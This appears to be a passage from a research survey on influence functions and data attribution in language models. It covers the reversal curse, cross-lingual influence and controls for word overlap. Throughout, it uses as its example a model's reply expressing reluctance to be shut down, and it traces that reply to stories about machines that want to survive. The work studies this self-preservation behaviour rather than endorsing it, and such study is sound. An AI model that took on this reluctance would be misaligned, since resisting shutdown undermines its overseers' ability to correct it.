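The argument works only if curvature is small compared with damping in every direction, not just in most. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the correction scales gradients by 10 in a flat direction and by about 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10, and the gradients of training documents tend to lie in the curved directions. Curvature may have been small enough in their experiments, where one of the two curvature-corrected methods gave almost the same results as plain gradient similarity, but this doesn't seem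 to be true in general. Schoenegger and Roth later found negligible correlation between rankings with and without a similar correction, and adding the $R$ correction raised TrackStar's retrieval score on C4 from 0.252 to 0.338.

The remaining explanation is that changes in the weights don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. However, an influence score depends on both the size and the direction of the shift. The weights of the two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about the distance expected if they had moved at right angles to each other.

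So the study gives good reason to distrust some estimators on LoRA-tuned models, but little reason to think that estimation error causes token overlap. The errors it found mostly brought in irrelevant documents, as plain gradient products did for the inflation query. A more direct test is to change which words the corpus shares with the query, as in the filtered-corpus experiments covered in a later section.

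### The top ten and the rest of the ranking

All of these retrieval results concern the top of a ranking. Reciprocal rank ignores everything below the first correct document, and TrackStar's top ten come from 365 million passages. Grosse and colleagues looked further down. They fitted several distributions to the 500 highest scores from a scan of over 5 million documents, and for most queries a power law fitted best. Under a power law, the share of documents in this tail with a score above $x$ is

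$$\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the score at which the tail begins. (The paper prints the exponent as $-\alpha$, but what it says about the variance is correct only with $-(\alpha-1)$.) For the shutdown query, $\alpha$ was 2.28. Halving the threshold therefore lets in about $2^{1.28} = 2.4$ times as many documents. Each band of scores holds 2.4 times as many documents as the band above it, with about half the influence each, and so carries roughly 1.2 times as much influence in total. The lower bands matter more in aggregate for as long as the power law holds, although nobody would notice any single document in them.

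This fits the earlier finding that the top 1 percent of documents accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence. In a scan of 10 million documents, that 1 percent is 100,000 documents, and a top-ten list shows one in ten thousand of them. A few documents also could not explain a whole completion, because its information content is much larger than the scores of single documents for the 52-billion-parameter model.

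The top ten documents can therefore all share words with the query even if most of the influence comes from lower-ranked documents that share only its theme. Suppose ten documents share a phrase with the query and score 0.1 each, while 100,000 share only its theme and score 0.0005 each. The phrase matches contribute 1 in total and the thematic matches contribute 50. Someone who reads only the top ten would see just the phrase matches, which supply about 2 percent of the combined influence.

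The numbers are invented, and the power law describes only how large the scores are, not what kinds of document receive them. The remainder could equally consist of documents that each share one common word with the query. Some of it may be noise, because Grosse and colleagues added up only the positive scores, so random errors that would otherwise cancel out inflate the total. Ruis and colleagues used all 5 million scores per question when they found correlations between reasoning problems, but those correlations don't separate shared procedure from shared phrasing. Sampling documents from the whole ranking in proportion to their influence, and recording what each one shares with the query, would better show what the remainder contains.

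## Word order and the reversal curse

BM25 gives the same score to any two documents that contain the same words in different orders. Influence scores can differ greatly between two such documents, so they must measure something other than shared words. Grosse and colleagues noticed the effect of word order in a query that completes "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". In the most influential documents, a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before Washington's name. For the larger models, this was true even though the phrasing varied a good deal.

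### Astrobia and gleem

To test the effect of word order, Grosse and colleagues wrote their own training texts, which were not in the corpus, and computed the influence each would have. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the completion "Zorald Pfaff", and the other was "Gleem is composed of" with the completion "hydrogenium and oxium". They invented the names so that the model would have to learn a new association, and they report that real facts gave similar patterns.

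They edited the texts in several ways, with the same outcome for both queries:

| Training text | Influence |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the same meaning and the completion's words still after the rest | Consistently high |
| Completion's words deleted | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Reduced |
| Irrelevant text | Near zero |
| Order reversed, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" | Much lower, but not zero |
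| Order reversed and the rest of the relation deleted | About the same as with the order reversed |

A text that repeats the whole prompt but leaves out the name has almost no influence, because the score concerns only the probability of the completion. The last two rows are more surprising, because deleting the presidency from the reversed sentence made essentially no difference to its influence. If that sentence had taught the model who was president of Astrobia, the deletion should have lowered its influence. Deleting "gleem" from the reversed texts about gleem also made essentially no difference. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the remaining influence comes from the name alone. Training on the name makes it a little more likely in general, whatever the text says about the person.

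The scores seem to reflect a one-way association from the office to the name. Influence persisted here when the sentence was paraphrased but not when it was reversed. The original Astrobia sentence and its reversal consist of exactly the same eleven words, so word overlap can't explain why their scores differ. Knowledge of the relation can't explain it either, because both sentences state the same fact.

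This is easier to understand given that a matching word adds more to the score when the contexts before it are similar. In the original sentence, the model predicts the name after reading about the presidency, as it does in the query. In the reversed sentence, it predicts the name with nothing before it, then predicts the presidency, which isn't part of the query's completion. Within the name, "Zorald" still comes before "Pfaff" in both sentences, and this matching context probably accounts for part of the remaining influence.

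Word order may also have affected the fact-tracing results. A sentence that gives the answer first still entails the fact, but on this evidence it would have little influence on the query. Such sentences could explain some of the gap that Chang and colleagues found between documents that state a fact and documents that raise the probability of the answer.

### Reversed translations

Order also matters in translation. One query is an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. Most of the top 100 documents for this query put English statements before their Mandarin translations. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages in these documents reduced influence by at least a factor of ten, and that some of the remaining scores could be noise. They found the same trend at other model sizes.

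In the published example, the text's score on the 52-billion-parameter model falls by only a factor of four, from 0.116 when each English sentence comes before its translation to 0.030 when it comes after. The Mandarin sentences alone score 0.020, so the English sentences add 0.096 when they come first and only 0.010 when they come second, a nearly tenfold difference.

This result is less puzzling than the Astrobia result. The query measures how well the model writes Mandarin, and a document with the Mandarin first mainly trains the model to write English. People also often translate better in one direction than the other. Still, a document can match the query in language, format and skill yet have little influence because its halves are in the wrong order.

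### Input and output layers

Grosse and colleagues suggest a mechanism. When the model predicts "George Washington" after reading "The first President of the United States was", it processes the words it has read from the bottom layers upwards, building increasingly abstract representations. The detailed prediction of the next words must form in the top layers. Learning the fact in this order therefore involves the lower layers' representation of the office and the upper layers' production of the name.

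If a training document reads "George Washington was the first President of the United States", the lower layers instead represent Washington, and the upper layers produce the name of his office. Because different layers don't share weights, changing how the lower layers represent Washington does not directly change how the upper layers produce his name.

The influence experiments don't test this hypothesis separately, but research on editing facts in models gives it some support. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the BAKE benchmark showed that an edit can change a model's answer to the forward question without changing its answer to the reverse question.

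### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found the same asymmetry in models' answers, without using influence functions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on facts about fictitious celebrities. In one group of 30 facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. A third group gave facts in both orders, in separate documents, to help the models learn that such facts are reversible.

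Berglund and colleagues then asked about the first two groups in both directions, using new wording. These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters:

| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that gets the answer wrong could still have learned something about the reverse direction. To check this, Berglund and colleagues prompted the models with the descriptions from the name-first facts and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs across four model sizes. Thirty facts are too few to rule out a small effect, but in 11 of the 12 runs the correct name was on average less likely than the random one.

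This agrees with the Astrobia experiments. Training on any of the names may have made all of them more likely, but comparing one trained name with another cancels out that effect. That would leave only knowledge of which name belongs to which description, and Berglund and colleagues found none.

With a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, the smallest GPT-3 model still answered none of the reversed questions correctly. A similar experiment used instructions for answering certain questions. The Llama-1 models followed more than 80 percent of these instructions when the question came before the answer, and less than 7 percent when the answer came first.

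The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Given a statement in one order and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of almost every size answered the reversed question correctly every time. The lowest score was 96.67 percent, for the smallest model in one of the two directions. Even a small model can therefore reverse a statement in its prompt, although a far larger one does not learn the reversed association from training on the statement.

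Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people, asking it for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It identified a parent 79 percent of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked it for a child of each parent, it named the celebrity in only 33 percent of cases, even though they counted a success if any of ten attempts was right. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since the second covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already supplied. The cause is uncertain because the training data are private, but Berglund and colleagues suspect that fewer texts mention the parent first.

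### Influence measured by fine-tuning on one sentence

Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured the influence of single sentences by training on them. They fine-tuned Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on one sentence about invented things at a time and measured how much its loss on other sentences changed, so the results don't depend on an approximation to the curvature.

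In these experiments, influence depended strongly on words and only weakly on meaning. After training on a chain of causes, the model was no more likely to generate a statement that the first item caused the last than one that the last caused the first. After training on statements that one thing belongs to a category, it could not distinguish a valid restatement in reverse order from an invalid one. Putting the same information in the prompt fixed the first problem and partly fixed the second.

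Their measure probably exaggerates the importance of words more than Grosse and colleagues' measure does, because it averages the loss over the whole sentence. A training sentence can therefore lower the loss just by making words from the beginning of the test sentence more likely. But the main failure, that training barely favours the correct direction over the wrong one, involves sentences with the same words.

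These relations also show why reversal isn't always desirable. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a statement doesn't necessarily produce a valid inverse. Dogs are mammals, but it doesn't follow that mammals are dogs. A model that linked any two things in both directions would do well on the celebrity questions but badly on questions like this one.

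### Prediction targets

Berglund and colleagues offer a brief explanation of the curse. Training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but the gradient is "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicts B after A, not on whether the model will later have to predict A from B.

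If this is right, the remedy is to make the model predict A during training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this with two pretrained models in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. BERT-Large reads a text in both directions and learns to fill in masked words. Gemma 3 4B reads from left to right, so they placed a partly masked copy of each sentence before the full version, and Gemma learned to reconstruct the missing words. During training, they showed the models the test facts in only one order.

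Ordinary next-word training left accuracy on reversed questions near zero. On the fictitious celebrities, masking raised it to 86.4 percent for BERT and 45.0 percent for Gemma. Repeating the training without ever masking A, so that the models never had to predict it, reduced accuracy to zero for both. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, so left-to-right processing can't be the whole cause of the curse. The result fits the mechanism Grosse and colleagues proposed, because A is only an input if the model never predicts it.

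Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the activations of the models that had overcome the curse. A model's activations for a fact and for the reversed fact were far apart, though they should be similar if the model stored each fact once, in a form that worked in both directions. A linear classifier also failed to distinguish the step from a fact to its reversal from the step to some other fact. For Gemma, the other fact could be any unrelated one, while for BERT it was mainly one about the same thing. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that the models had learned two separate associations, but a linear classifier can't rule out a nonlinear link between them.

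### Remedies

Many remedies supply the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They attribute the problem's persistence at trillions of training tokens to Zipf's law, by which a few things come up very often and most come up rarely. A fact that a corpus mentions only a few times may never appear in the other order.

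Other researchers changed the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80 percent on a celebrity task where Llama got 0. BICO, a fine-tuning method that gives Llama bidirectional attention, raised its accuracy on that task by about 70 percentage points. However, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* cites recent analyses in which reversal failures persisted despite bidirectional attention.

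A different approach keeps ordinary next-word training and never shows the model statements that lead from B to A. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) first analysed a one-layer transformer. When the model is trained only on statements that lead from A to B, its weights from B back to each candidate A are all the same, so the right answer scores no higher than the wrong ones.

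They then proved that adding statements linking each thing to itself makes the right answer score highest. Roughly, gradient descent tends to find simple weight matrices, and the simplest matrix that fits both kinds of statement also links B back to the correct A. The proof assumes that the model represents a relation and its inverse, such as "husband" and "wife", as exact opposites.

In practice, the wording of the training data matters. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 made-up couples. When the training data stated only who each wife's husband was, the model never learned to name a husband's wife. Adding statements such as "the name of Alice is Alice" didn't help. Accuracy rose to about 50 percent when they added both "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "the name of Bob is Bob" for each couple and repeated the original fact six times. Accuracy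 was nearly 100 percent for one-token names and 10 percent for three-token names.

The successful statements train the model to produce "Alice" after a question about a wife, so they meet the condition that A must be a prediction target. But none of them connects Bob's name to Alice's in that order, so the model had to combine them with the original fact. This is some evidence that a one-way document can contribute to a reversed answer if the rest of the training data is suitable.

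### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still have trouble with facts they have learned in only one order. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on such facts, including those about the fictitious celebrities. They also trained it to output the celebrities' names at random, because otherwise it might never produce them. Then they used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length about what it had learned.

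Given a description, the model could guess a name, recall that person's description and check whether it matched, but it did not learn to go directly from the description to the name. Guessing and checking raised its accuracy well above chance, though the checks were unreliable and the model remained far less accurate than when it had the training data in its prompt. This method only requires recalling descriptions from names, the direction the model learned, so its success doesn't show that the model stored the reverse association.

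In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Reverse questions, whose answers came first in the source text, were harder for the models than direct questions when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not in multiple choice. Reasoning before answering especially helped with reverse questions and rare facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the facts but can't always recall them.

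Another explanation for the multiple-choice result is that the models needed only the forward association, from the band to the club. For example, one question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If Oasis is among the options, a model can recall where Oasis first played and see that it matches. A correct choice is therefore no evidence of an association from the club to the band. The study also can't show what models learn from one-way text, since the models' training data may give many of these facts in both orders.

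### Local estimates and long training

Grosse and colleagues stress that their experiments concern influence functions, not training as a whole. A model might still learn to reverse facts gradually, through changes that a local estimate misses.

The fine-tuning studies make this unlikely for ordinary next-word training on one-way facts. Berglund and colleagues trained models on their documents ten times, with 30 paraphrases of each fact, and the models still could not reverse the facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on relations between 1,000 invented entities. The training data contained both directions of every fact except 200, which appeared in only one direction. The model's accuracy on the reverse of those 200 was near zero. It should have succeeded if repetition and many examples of reversal were enough.

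The one-layer theory and the experiments with couples give a better reason for doubt. Within a few steps of fine-tuning, the Llama model learned to answer nearly every question about Bob's wife with "Bob". It mostly abandoned this shortcut over the first 200 steps, and its accuracy on the real answers rose slowly as training continued. A test that trained the model for one step at the start could therefore have suggested that the documents teach the wrong answer.

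Scores computed from the final weights might fail because of saturation, as with fact tracing. The loss on the training statements had fallen to zero by the end of training, so statements that taught the model to name Bob's wife could appear to have almost no influence on its answer. Scoring each statement separately would also fail to show that "Alice's husband is Bob" helped with the reversed question only when the linking statements were present. Ma and colleagues did not compute influence scores, so how badly the scores would fail here is unknown.

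## Influence across languages

Translation is a strong test of abstract influence because it keeps a text's meaning but nearly none of its words. If an English document makes a Korean reply more likely, shared wording can hardly be the reason. By contrast, reversing a sentence removes most of its influence even though all the words remain.

The test is also hard to pass because the embedding and output layers depend heavily on matching tokens. A sizeable score therefore has to come from the layers in between, which must represent the two texts in similar ways.

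### Two queries in Korean and Turkish

Grosse and colleagues tried this with the shutdown query and a short factual query about water. For each of their four models, they took the ten English documents with the most influence on each English query. They then translated the queries by hand into Korean and Turkish and scored the same documents again. On the 810-million-parameter model, the documents had almost no influence on the translated queries, but this influence grew gradually with model size.

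The experiment is small, with 160 scores from ten documents, two queries, two languages and four models. Grosse and colleagues show the scores as shades of colour without printing the numbers, so readers can only roughly judge how much influence remained after translation. The experiment also includes no Korean or Turkish documents for comparison.

Each model had its own list of ten documents, which makes the model sizes harder to compare. For the shutdown query, the small model's documents mostly matched the wording, which translation removes, while the large model's mostly matched the theme, which translation preserves. The result may therefore be largely another form of the earlier finding about abstraction. It is also unclear whether English documents outside the small model's top ten influenced its Korean replies.

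The small model may have been bad at Korean and Turkish. If so, its errors on the translated reply would mostly be basic language errors, which an English story about survival would not help correct.

### Fine-tuning in five languages

In *How do languages influence each other?*, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) studied many more training examples, but on a smaller model and simpler tasks. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and whether a product review is positive. Each task had 2,000 training examples in each of five languages. They used TracIn with rescaled gradients to find the 100 most helpful training examples for each of 25 test examples per language.

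Many of the most helpful training examples came from other languages. Even when the researchers doubled the paraphrase data in one language, more than half of that language's top 100 training examples still came from the other four languages, except for Korean. One test example paired a Spanish sentence listing a man's professional societies with a version that listed them in a different order. The three most helpful training examples for it were in German, English and French, and all of them also reordered a list without changing its meaning.

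For the first two tasks, the training data in the five languages were translations of each other, which could exaggerate the sharing between languages. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, around 60 percent of the helpful examples from other languages were translations of helpful examples in the test language. In the paraphrase task, 31 to 46 percent were. The product reviews were not translations. On that task, the model relied about 10 percentage points more on data in the test language, but it still drew heavily on the other languages.

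Korean examples made up about 13 percent of the most helpful paraphrase examples on average. But only about 11 percent of these were written entirely in Korean script. One Korean training example keeps names such as "Danilo Rapadas" in Latin letters, as in the French and Spanish versions. Choenni and colleagues acknowledge that such mixing of scripts might explain the influence.

Influence between languages also arises more easily in classification than in text generation. A classifier uses the same labels for every language, so a French and a Korean example with the same label push its output layer in the same direction. When a model generates text, the next words in French and Korean are usually different tokens, so the examples lose this source of similarity. Choenni and colleagues suspect that models may share less between languages when they generate text.

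### Concepts shared between languages

Research on models' internal activations gives a reason to expect influence between languages. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar activations in a model's intermediate layers. With the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer, these activations can be decoded into words in the language that dominated pretraining, even when the input is in another language. Changing the activations using English words also steers the model's output on non-English text.

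*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Claude uses the same core features (patterns of activation that track a recognisable concept) when asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages. In the version of this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers used prompts in English, French and Chinese, and assigned 27 features to the part of the computation that the languages share. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of the computation for all three languages.

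They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time, so the features affect the answer in all three languages. But the replacement had to be six times as strong as normal, which suggests the diagram leaves out part of the mechanism.

The same researchers also translated paragraphs on many topics and compared which features were active in each version. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts. This difference between the models fits the growth of influence on the Korean query, although the researchers compared only two models.

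It is less clear whether these middle layers work in English. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features seem to be multilingual, but they connect more directly to English output words than to French or Chinese ones, so English is a kind of default. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the proportion of English in the training data and found that shared representations formed even without English or any dominant language. The preference for English may therefore come from the training data.

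*On the Similarity of Circuits Across Languages* found a single direction in Gemma 2B's activations that tracks whether a subject is singular or plural in both English and Spanish. Changing the activations along this direction changes the model's predictions.

### Names and loanwords

Translation usually leaves digits unchanged, along with many names, particularly between languages that use the same script. An English document about Paris and France can help a model answer a French question about them because both names are spelled the same way. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) suggests that this is why facts about named things are easier to transfer from English. Transfer helped languages in Latin script across a wide range of facts, and it also helped languages in other scripts, for instance on facts about manufacturers and musical instruments.

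Shared spellings can affect prediction even when the meanings differ. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) trained models on Dutch and English and varied which word forms had the same token in both languages. Cognates and loanwords became easier to predict when they shared a token, and so did false friends, which look the same but mean different things. The effect disappeared when the two languages shared tokens only for names and punctuation.

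Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, also trained bilingual models with different amounts of shared vocabulary. The models' representations reflected meaning across languages when the vocabularies overlapped at all, even if the shared words had different meanings, but did so much less when the vocabularies were separate. Models with overlap also did better on tests of inference and question answering, and their performance generally improved as overlap increased. Shared tokens can therefore help a model develop shared concepts, which later allow texts with no tokens in common to influence each other.

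The order in which models learn to translate is consistent with this. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved it 200 times during training. They tested it on translating single words between every pair of languages. The model first learned word pairs with identical tokens, then pairs with some tokens in common. It began to translate pairs with no shared tokens only after about 11 billion tokens of training. At first it often copied tokens when it should have translated them. For example, when asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, it answered "irréparable" instead of "erroné".

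The model's middle layers developed the ability to translate before the whole model could use it. Körner and colleagues combined middle layers from partway through training with the first and last layers of the final model. This combination reached 90 percent of the final model's accuracy once the middle layers had trained on 18.8 billion tokens. However, the final model's accuracy was only 32.1 percent, and training had not converged.

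Körner and colleagues also used a form of data attribution during pretraining. They added up the scores over whole collections of text, instead of ranking individual documents, to find the layers involved in copying. They warn that these scores do not show what would happen if the training data changed.

Shared names and digits are a poor explanation for the shutdown result, because the translated replies contain neither, and Korean has its own script. But shared words elsewhere in the corpus could still have helped the model learn to link the languages.

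### Parallel text in the corpus

Web pages often contain the same passage in two languages, as in bilingual dictionaries, rental listings and thesis abstracts. Such passages, called parallel text, give a model direct evidence of which words correspond. Grosse and colleagues' corpus contained some, including the English-Mandarin documents mentioned earlier.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English paired with French, German or Spanish to test how much mixed-language documents matter. They used 60 billion tokens per language. One version of each corpus contained all the documents, and another left out the roughly 2 percent that mixed the two languages. A third version restored only the parallel documents, which contain translations, and a fourth restored only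 the code-switching documents, which alternate between the languages without translation.

They measured translation with BLEU, a score based on the runs of words that a translation shares with a reference translation:

| Training data | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 |
| No mixed-language documents | 9.8 |
| Parallel documents restored | 20.2 |
| Code-switching documents restored | 12.4 |

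Restoring the parallel documents brought back most of the lost performance, though they made up only 14 percent of the mixed-language documents. Restoring the code-switching documents, which made up 72 percent, helped much less. So code-switching seems a weak explanation for translation ability in general, even if it accounts for much of the Korean influence in the fine-tuning study.

Other abilities depended less on mixed-language documents. The score fell from 30.4 to 27.5 on a test with the passage in one language and the question and answer in another. It did not fall on a similar test with the answer in the same language as the passage. Shao and colleagues also report stable results on reasoning tests, but this is weaker evidence of sharing between languages because most of those tests use one language at a time and the models had seen plenty of text in each.

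The activations show a similar split. Shao and colleagues checked how often the closest match to a sentence in the other language was its translation. In a middle layer, the rate was 93.7 percent with all documents and 92.5 percent without the mixed ones. For single words, it fell from 68.7 to 55.1 percent in that layer and from 40.7 to 19.7 percent in an earlier one. Models can therefore develop similar representations of whole sentences with little or no parallel text, at least for European languages that share an alphabet and many words.

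This matters for the shutdown query because its influential documents are related to it only loosely, by theme. Parallel text may have strengthened the influence between languages, but the results for sentences suggest that it wasn't strictly necessary. Shao and colleagues did not test a pair like English and Korean.

### Facts that do not cross languages

Shared concepts would suggest that a model can learn a fact in one language and use it in another, but models are often bad at this. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured the failure directly by adding 2,048 invented facts to the pretraining data. They divided the facts into 16 groups and showed each group to the model 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, covering every combination. Afterwards, they asked multiple-choice questions in both languages and fitted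 the equation

$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times the model saw the fact in languages $A$ and $B$. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the value of seeing the fact in the other language, relative to seeing it in the language of the question. It would be 100 percent if the language made no difference and 0 if the fact did not cross over at all. They averaged the ratio over both directions.

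By one measure, for a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, seeing a fact 1,000 times in one language had about the same effect as seeing it nine times in the other, a ratio of 0.9 percent.

Real languages differ in grammar, script and subject matter as well as in tokens. To isolate the effect of tokens, Gaber and colleagues made two copies of English that were identical except that every word piece, including digits and punctuation, had a different token in each copy.

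| Training setup | Relative value of the other language |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% |
| Two natural languages, 7-billion-parameter model | 5.9% |
| Two copies of English | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English, 7-billion-parameter model | −1.5% |
| Two copies of English, same documents in both | −0.1% |
| Two copies, 20% of each token's embedding shared | 8.6% |
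| Two copies, 50% of each token's embedding shared | 82.7% |

The small negative values are probably noise. With no tokens in common, the models learned English twice and did not connect the two copies. The two sets of embeddings had a similar structure, and a simple linear transformation could largely align them, but tokens for the same word did not have similar embeddings. Similar structure alone is therefore not enough for facts to transfer from one copy to the other. When the researchers gave matching tokens identical embeddings at the start of training, the value reached 78.6 percent. These embeddings moved apart during training.

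Separate tokens are only part of the problem for natural languages. When Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary, so that both languages used the same tokens, the value rose to at most 12.6 percent. Randomly swapping words for their translations during pretraining gave 2.2 percent, and training the model to produce similar activations for parallel passages gave 2.5 percent.

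Other studies also find limited transfer. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed all Persian text about certain people and things before continuing to train an English model on Persian, then tested in Persian whether the model could use what it had learned about them in English. The transfer score was 39.9 percent, which suggests some of the knowledge was accessible but most was not. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) attributes such failures to models forming separate representations of the same fact in each language very early in training. Separation is more likely when the language of a text is easy to detect and useful for prediction.

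Sharing part of a mechanism across languages may not be enough for a model to work well in every language. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, studied questions that require combining several facts. The models used the same attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) across languages, but in languages with less training data these heads failed to pass information to the right place.

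These failures seem hard to reconcile with the results for translated queries, where English documents did influence Korean and Turkish replies. Model size may explain part of the difference, because the largest model in the 2023 study had 52 billion parameters and Gaber and colleagues' largest had 7 billion. The two copies of English also lacked everything that might connect real languages, including shared names, digits and parallel text within a document.

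The measures also differ in sensitivity. An influence score can detect a very small change in log-probability, while a multiple-choice question shows a change only if the answer changes. The content differs too, since a fact about an invented company depends on a few specific words, whereas a reluctance to be shut down resembles many stories about wanting to live. Gaber and colleagues found that bilingual training slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary text, even though facts barely transferred between the languages.

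### From a shared concept to a particular document

Suppose a model has a feature that activates whenever a character doesn't want to die, in both English and Korean text. Training on the scene with Hal and the departing crew would adjust the weights that respond to this feature. Since the Korean shutdown reply also depends on those weights, training on the scene could make the reply more likely.

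If a model uses the same feature for English and Korean text, an English document could influence a Korean reply through that feature. Finding the shared feature doesn't show that a particular document did so, or that the model would have behaved differently without it. Any other document that activates the feature, including a Korean one, could have the same effect.

The fine-tuning study suggests that other training examples can replace the ones a model relied on. When Choenni and colleagues left Korean out of the training data, the model still classified 74 percent of Korean paraphrase examples correctly. Only 5 percent of its most helpful training examples were translations of the Korean examples that had helped before, and only 4 percent of the examples from other languages that had ranked highly before did so again.

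Models can also develop similar mechanisms from entirely different documents. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared how models handle grammar in English and Chinese, and found evidence that they use the same circuit when the grammar works the same way in both languages. Their comparison included models trained on only one of the languages, and if an English-only and a Chinese-only model have similar circuits, they must have learned them from different text.

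Correct answers in two languages are weak evidence that a model learned the fact from a shared source. According to research cited in *Skill Issue* (2026), models often store a fact separately in each language even when their answers agree. A model may, for example, have learned the fact in English from an English document and in Korean from a Korean one.

A score for a single document also doesn't necessarily reflect the other text that the document's influence depends on. If the model learned from a bilingual dictionary that certain Korean and English words correspond, the scene with Hal might have no effect on the Korean reply without that dictionary. The dictionary might still receive a low score because it has nothing to do with survival. As with the statements that helped models reverse facts, the effect depends on the documents in combination.

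Controlled exposure avoids much of this uncertainty because the researchers know which language each fact appeared in and how often. Gaber and colleagues used it only for facts, but the same design could test attitudes by training a model on English-only stories about machines that resist being shut down, then measuring the attitudes in its Korean replies.

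## How to control for word overlap

A story about a computer that fears being switched off will usually share words with an assistant's reply about being switched off. A high influence score for the story on that reply counts as abstract influence only if the shared words don't explain it.

Other explanations need ruling out, and no single control deals with all of them. The document and the query may share a stock opening or a layout. The document may be so short that one matching name makes up most of its gradient. The score may be an estimation error that a reader later explains by finding a connection, as one crowdworker did between economic inflation and lava. Or the researchers may have scored only documents that already resembled the query in meaning.

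### Rewording the query

If translation isn't practical, researchers can paraphrase the query and check whether the same documents still rank near the top. The paraphrase has to change the completion as well as the prompt. Rewording the question about inflation but keeping "the Consumer Price Index" as the answer would leave the most important overlap in place.

A paraphrase also introduces new words that can overlap with training documents. If "continue existing" becomes "carry on living", documents about the cost of living may move up the ranking just because they contain "living". Several paraphrases with few words in common are therefore better than one. The model may also assign some paraphrases a much lower probability than the original reply, which can change the ranking for reasons unrelated to meaning.

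Changing names is a narrower version of the same control. Grosse and colleagues gave the binary search function meaningless variable names, and Akyürek and colleagues wrote each made-up name in four forms. This only works if the query and the document share no other distinctive word. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes a benchmark in which a 4-billion-parameter model learns invented facts, and the queries use a format that appears in none of the documents teaching those facts. BM25 still found the right documents easily. In one task, the query and the documents shared the name of an invented function. In another, where the model learned rules for sorting objects into queues, they shared the attribute that decides the queue, such as "stalled". Replacing those words too would remove the overlap, but the model might then be unable to connect the query to the right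 fact.

### Adding distractors

The same benchmark includes distractors, documents that copy the format of the queries but describe a different function. When the researchers added as many distractors as there were documents stating the facts, TRAK found almost none of the right documents, and EK-FAC found fewer than before.

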